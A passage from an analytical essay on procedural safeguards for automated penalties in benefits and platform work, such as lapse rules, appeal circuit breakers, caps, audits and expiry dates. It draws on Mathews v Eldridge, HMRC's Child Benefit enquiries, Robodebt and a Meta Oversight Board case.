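- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how far more procedure would reduce it
- the public interest, including the cost and the administrative work.

Disability benefits did not depend on being poor, so the court thought wrongly losing them would usually do less harm than losing welfare. The decisions rested mainly on medical reports, which a hearing would do little to improve. Paying people until they had a hearing would be expensive, because most would ask for one. Justice Brennan dissented, calling the claim about lesser harm speculative. After Eldridge's benefits stopped, his lender had foreclosed on the family's home and creditors had taken their furniture, leaving the parents and children to sleep in one bed.

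Eldridge's supporters pointed out that 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions were reversed. The court preferred the overall reversal rate, which was 12.2%, or 3.3% if cases corrected at the earlier, quicker reconsideration stage were excluded. Those lower figures count everyone who did not appeal as correctly refused, although nobody had rechecked their cases.

Even *Mathews* does not support penalties without warning. The courier got less than Eldridge, who received a summary of the evidence and could answer it before his payments stopped. The two rulings limit American public bodies, not private platforms, but any operator could weigh the same three factors.

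### A rule for acting before review

Let p be the chance that a flagged person is a violator. Let H be the harm that acting at once would prevent, and W the harm that a wrongful penalty would do during the wait. If the operator waits, the expected harm is pH. If it acts first, the expected harm is (1 − p)W. It should therefore act first only if:

pH > (1 − p)W

In the earlier screening example, 68% of the people flagged were innocent, so p is 0.32. Dividing 0.68 by 0.32 gives 2.1, so H must be more than about 2.1 times W.

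Judges face a similar choice when someone asks for an order before a trial. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, the American appeals judge Posner (1986) set out a formula with the same structure for deciding whether to grant one. He counted only harm that a later award of damages could not repair, which is a useful limit for automated penalties too. If an agency will refund a wrongly withheld payment, W is mostly the harm done before the refund, such as missed rent. Posner offered the formula as an aid to analysis rather than a new legal standard, and acknowledged that judges usually cannot put numbers on the factors.

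The following values are assumptions, with p set at 0.32 in each case:

| Case | Wait | H | W | pH | (1 − p)W | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver reported as drunk | Two days | £2,000 | £300 | £640 | £204 | Act first |
| Disputed benefit debt of £2,000 | One month | £40 | £150 | £13 | £102 | Wait |
| Courier with a low customer rating | One week | £30 | £500 | £10 | £340 | Wait |

For the driver, H is based on a one in 1,000 chance of a crash that does £2 million of harm, and W is two days' lost earnings. For the debt, H is based on a 2% chance that she could pay now but not in a month, and W covers the borrowing and late fees she would face if the agency took her rent money. For the courier, H is a week of refunds for poor service, and W is a week's pay.

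With these values, a company should suspend the driver if there is more than a 13% chance that the report is true. The agency would need to be 79% sure of the debt before collecting it, and the platform 94% sure about the courier. If the company paid the driver during the two days, W would fall and the case for suspending him would be stronger. If its review took six weeks, he might lose a leased car, so an organization that acts first should set a deadline for the review.

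HMRC's Child Benefit exercise shows how much p can vary. In the pilot, 61% of the claimants under enquiry were ineligible, which the National Audit Office reports confirmed HMRC's reasons for suspending payments immediately. At that rate, H had to be more than 0.64 times W. In the first full rollout, 39% were ineligible, so H had to be more than about 1.6 times W. Marks's figures for Northern Ireland show that only 82 of 826 claimants were ineligible, so H had to be more than about nine times W. HMRC normally suspended payments immediately in all three groups.

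The operator usually chooses the values. Because it bears much of H while the penalised person bears W, it has an incentive to underestimate W, so a regulator, a union or a panel of claimants should check its figures.

### Penalties that lapse and appeals that suspend them

According to Amazon's lawyer, a dismissal at the company's Baltimore warehouse went ahead unless a manager stopped it. A lapse rule reverses this default. The software can propose a penalty or impose a temporary one, but either expires after, say, 72 hours unless a person confirms it and gives a reason. If the reviewers are ill or the company hired too few of them, people keep their accounts.

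Letting unreviewed penalties lapse means that some violators escape. In the earlier staffing example, two reviewers who spent 20 minutes on each case left 1,970 of the month's penalties undecided, and all of those would lapse. If the reviewers picked their cases at random, about 1,330 of the lapsed penalties would have been against innocent people and 640 against violators. The company could catch more violators by hiring more reviewers, and it has more reason to do so under this rule than when unreviewed penalties stand. The rule doesn't prevent rubber-stamping, because a reviewer can still confirm every penalty just before the deadline. Nobody appears to have published a trial of such a rule for automated penalties.

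Robodebt collected money from people who were still disputing their debts. If an appeal suspends the penalty, the software has to check for an open dispute before each collection step, such as a deduction from benefits or a claim on a tax refund. Suspending action during an appeal has worked at scale. By 1975, according to *Mathews*, federal rules required states to provide all the *Goldberg* protections in the main federally supported welfare programmes.

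The main drawback is that people may appeal just to delay the penalty. Conversely, when people have to claim a right, many of those it could help will not do so. In HMRC's pilot, staff invited claimants whose payments had stopped to a telephone interview, and so few took part that HMRC dropped the interviews.

HMRC now continues payments for at least a month after its first letter, which protects people who haven't appealed. That would have helped people such as Sharna Vincent, whose case appears in The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data*. Her family had booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but could not go because of a serious illness. The letter arrived two years later, when HMRC was still suspending payments as soon as it opened an enquiry.

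The new process is the closest thing to a real test of asking first. Marks reports that almost half of the first 650 or so closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. The difference cannot be attributed to the wait alone, because HMRC also restored the employment check, added ferry and rail records, and excluded people who had travelled from Northern Ireland to Ireland. The share may also change as more cases close. In the first rollout, it rose from 8% in December to 41% in February, probably because eligible families replied early and HMRC only later ended the claims of those who had not replied.

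### Caps and automatic shutdown

A cap keeps penalties to a number that reviewers can handle. If each case takes 20 minutes, the cap is 480 penalties a month per full-time reviewer, and it falls when a reviewer leaves. HMRC increased its new enquiries from 200–400 a week in August 2025 to 1,400–5,200 a week from mid-September, without the experienced staff it had planned to use.

When HMRC restarted in March 2026 with 50 cases a week, a separate team checked how staff had handled each one. HMRC raised the number to 100 a week in the second half of April. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries in total but closed only about 650. Many of the others were probably waiting for claimants to reply. Even so, a cap on new cases lets a queue build up, which a cap on open cases would prevent. With either cap, the operator finds fewer violators each month.

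Automatic shutdown is for errors that continue after people have won their appeals. In one case the Oversight Board examined, Meta had wrongly added a cartoon of Colombian police beating a man to a bank of prohibited images, and software then removed matching posts. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the board took up the case.

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, updated in 2023, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that some of its teams were using. It pauses removals of matching items after a few successful appeals, if these are a reasonable share of all appeals, so that staff can review the items again. Meta expected more teams to adopt it but declined to publish error rates for each bank, so outsiders cannot tell how well it works. A breaker set to trip after ten successful appeals would probably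 have stopped removals of the cartoon by the eleventh appeal.

Reversals can come too late to be a useful warning. In about four-fifths of the roughly 3,000 Child Benefit cases that HMRC had closed by the end of October 2025, the claimant was eligible, twice the share in the pilot. By then HMRC had opened all 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments in most of them. Early results also overstate the error rate if innocent people reply first, so an operator should compare them with results from the same stage of an earlier run.

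A limit on volume stops a system sooner. A limit of 1,000 new enquiries a week would have stopped HMRC's system in September, about a month before managers noticed the problem. But the managers had planned the increase and might have raised the limit, so someone outside their team should have to approve a restart.

A stop can also apply to one person. Marks says HMRC is considering ways to avoid investigating people again for the same suspected absence. This would protect a family whose unusual route home triggers the same false match each year.

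### Random audits of people who did not appeal

An appeals breaker cannot detect errors that nobody reports. To find them, an operator can regularly take a random sample of unappealed penalties and investigate each one thoroughly, including by contacting the person. If 60 out of 300 sampled penalties were wrong, the estimated error rate among unappealed penalties would be 20%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. At an hour per case, the audit would take one reviewer just under two months. The operator should cancel the wrongful penalties it finds and look for others with the same cause.

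HMRC did something similar in October and November 2025, though it checked employment records for all its open enquiries rather than a random sample. It removed 5,327 cases, 22% of the total, and restored some payments automatically. This shows that an agency can find many of its own mistakes without waiting for each person to prove one.

An audit can also show whether errors fall on one group. HMRC's results for Northern Ireland, where 90% of the people it investigated were eligible, would have stood out even in a modest sample. The National Audit Office has recommended that HMRC analyse how the risks vary between groups of claimants.

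### Expiry dates and a named official

Robodebt ran for years after lawyers first warned about it, partly because nobody had to decide whether to continue. An expiry date forces that decision. The software stops issuing penalties after, say, a year unless somebody renews its authority to do so. Preparing for each renewal takes the operator time, and a useful system may stop if the decision is late.

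The UK already has a partial version in the Digital Economy Act, which gave HMRC its legal basis for using the travel data and requires a pilot before wider use. A cross-government board considered HMRC's request in June 2025, reviewed its results and recommended the full rollout. But HMRC had already decided at a workshop in May to drop the employment check at the start of the process that produced those results. HMRC did not have to tell the board about such changes, and the board's remit did not cover how staff would handle cases.

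An expiry rule therefore also needs to end approval when the operator makes an important change to the data, the threshold, the checks or the staffing. If the system uses an AI agent, a new model should count as an important change, given how differently models judged the same worker in Andon Labs' replays.

A named official should make the renewal decision, since HMRC's exercise had nobody in overall charge. The official would sign a short public statement giving the number of penalties, the share reversed, the audited error rate and the average time taken to correct a mistake, which HMRC could not have supplied. A directorate took responsibility for HMRC's process in January 2026, and a working group now decides how fast to expand it. These changes are too recent to show whether clear responsibility prevents errors.

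The signature could become a formality, just like the approval of individual cases. An official who has promised savings from the system has a strong reason to renew it, as the managers behind Robodebt did, so someone whose budget doesn't depend on the system should decide whether to renew it.

### Fraud, bias and cost

Justice Black dissented in *Goldberg* because he thought the ruling left the government helpless against fraud. The government would have to keep paying people it believed had no right to the money, and many of them could never repay it. The majority conceded that the state probably would not recover these payments, but said it could limit the loss by holding hearings promptly.

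That loss depends on how long the wait lasts. A British family with two children receives £44.95 a week in Child Benefit, or about £195 a month. HMRC estimated that the first rollout saved £60 million by finding about 9,300 ineligible claims, an average of roughly £6,450 each. A month's delay would cost about 3% of that. Marks expects total savings to fall below the original estimate of £350 million, but he does not say how much of this is due to asking first.

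Delay is more dangerous when a fraudster can empty an account within hours. In such cases, a platform could hold the disputed withdrawal immediately and let the person continue to work. Making it easier to prove innocence also raises the risk of clearing the wrong people. HMRC let some claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and the National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of evidence. Some of the families HMRC cleared may not have been eligible.

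Human reviewers are biased too, as the experiment with human resources and banking professionals showed, but automated decisions are not always more neutral. In the Colombian case, automation repeated one mistaken human decision across the platform. An operator can reduce reviewers' bias by assigning cases at random, hiding names and photographs, and auditing the penalties they cancel as well as those they confirm. It could also allow reviewers to lift penalties but never to make them harsher. That would stop a prejudiced reviewer from adding to a penalty, although she could still be lenient only with people she liked.

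The cost of human review is a serious objection for a platform that makes millions of small decisions a day. Such a platform can often act first and audit a sample, because briefly hiding a single post or advertisement usually does little harm. Reviewers can then concentrate on penalties with a high W, such as dismissals, debts and account closures, which are much less common.

Public agencies may be able to afford more human checks than they suggest. HMRC expected its travel-data exercise and some smaller ones to save £389 million over five years at a cost of £28 million, a return of about 14 to 1. The Treasury and the Cabinet Office normally expect at least 3 to 1. If finding the planned 75,000 ineligible claims took 150,000 enquiries, an extra hour of staff time on each, at an assumed £40 an hour, would add £6 million and leave a return of more than 11 to 1. Skipping the check of employment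 records at the start also cost money, because HMRC had to answer thousands of calls and then check the records anyway.
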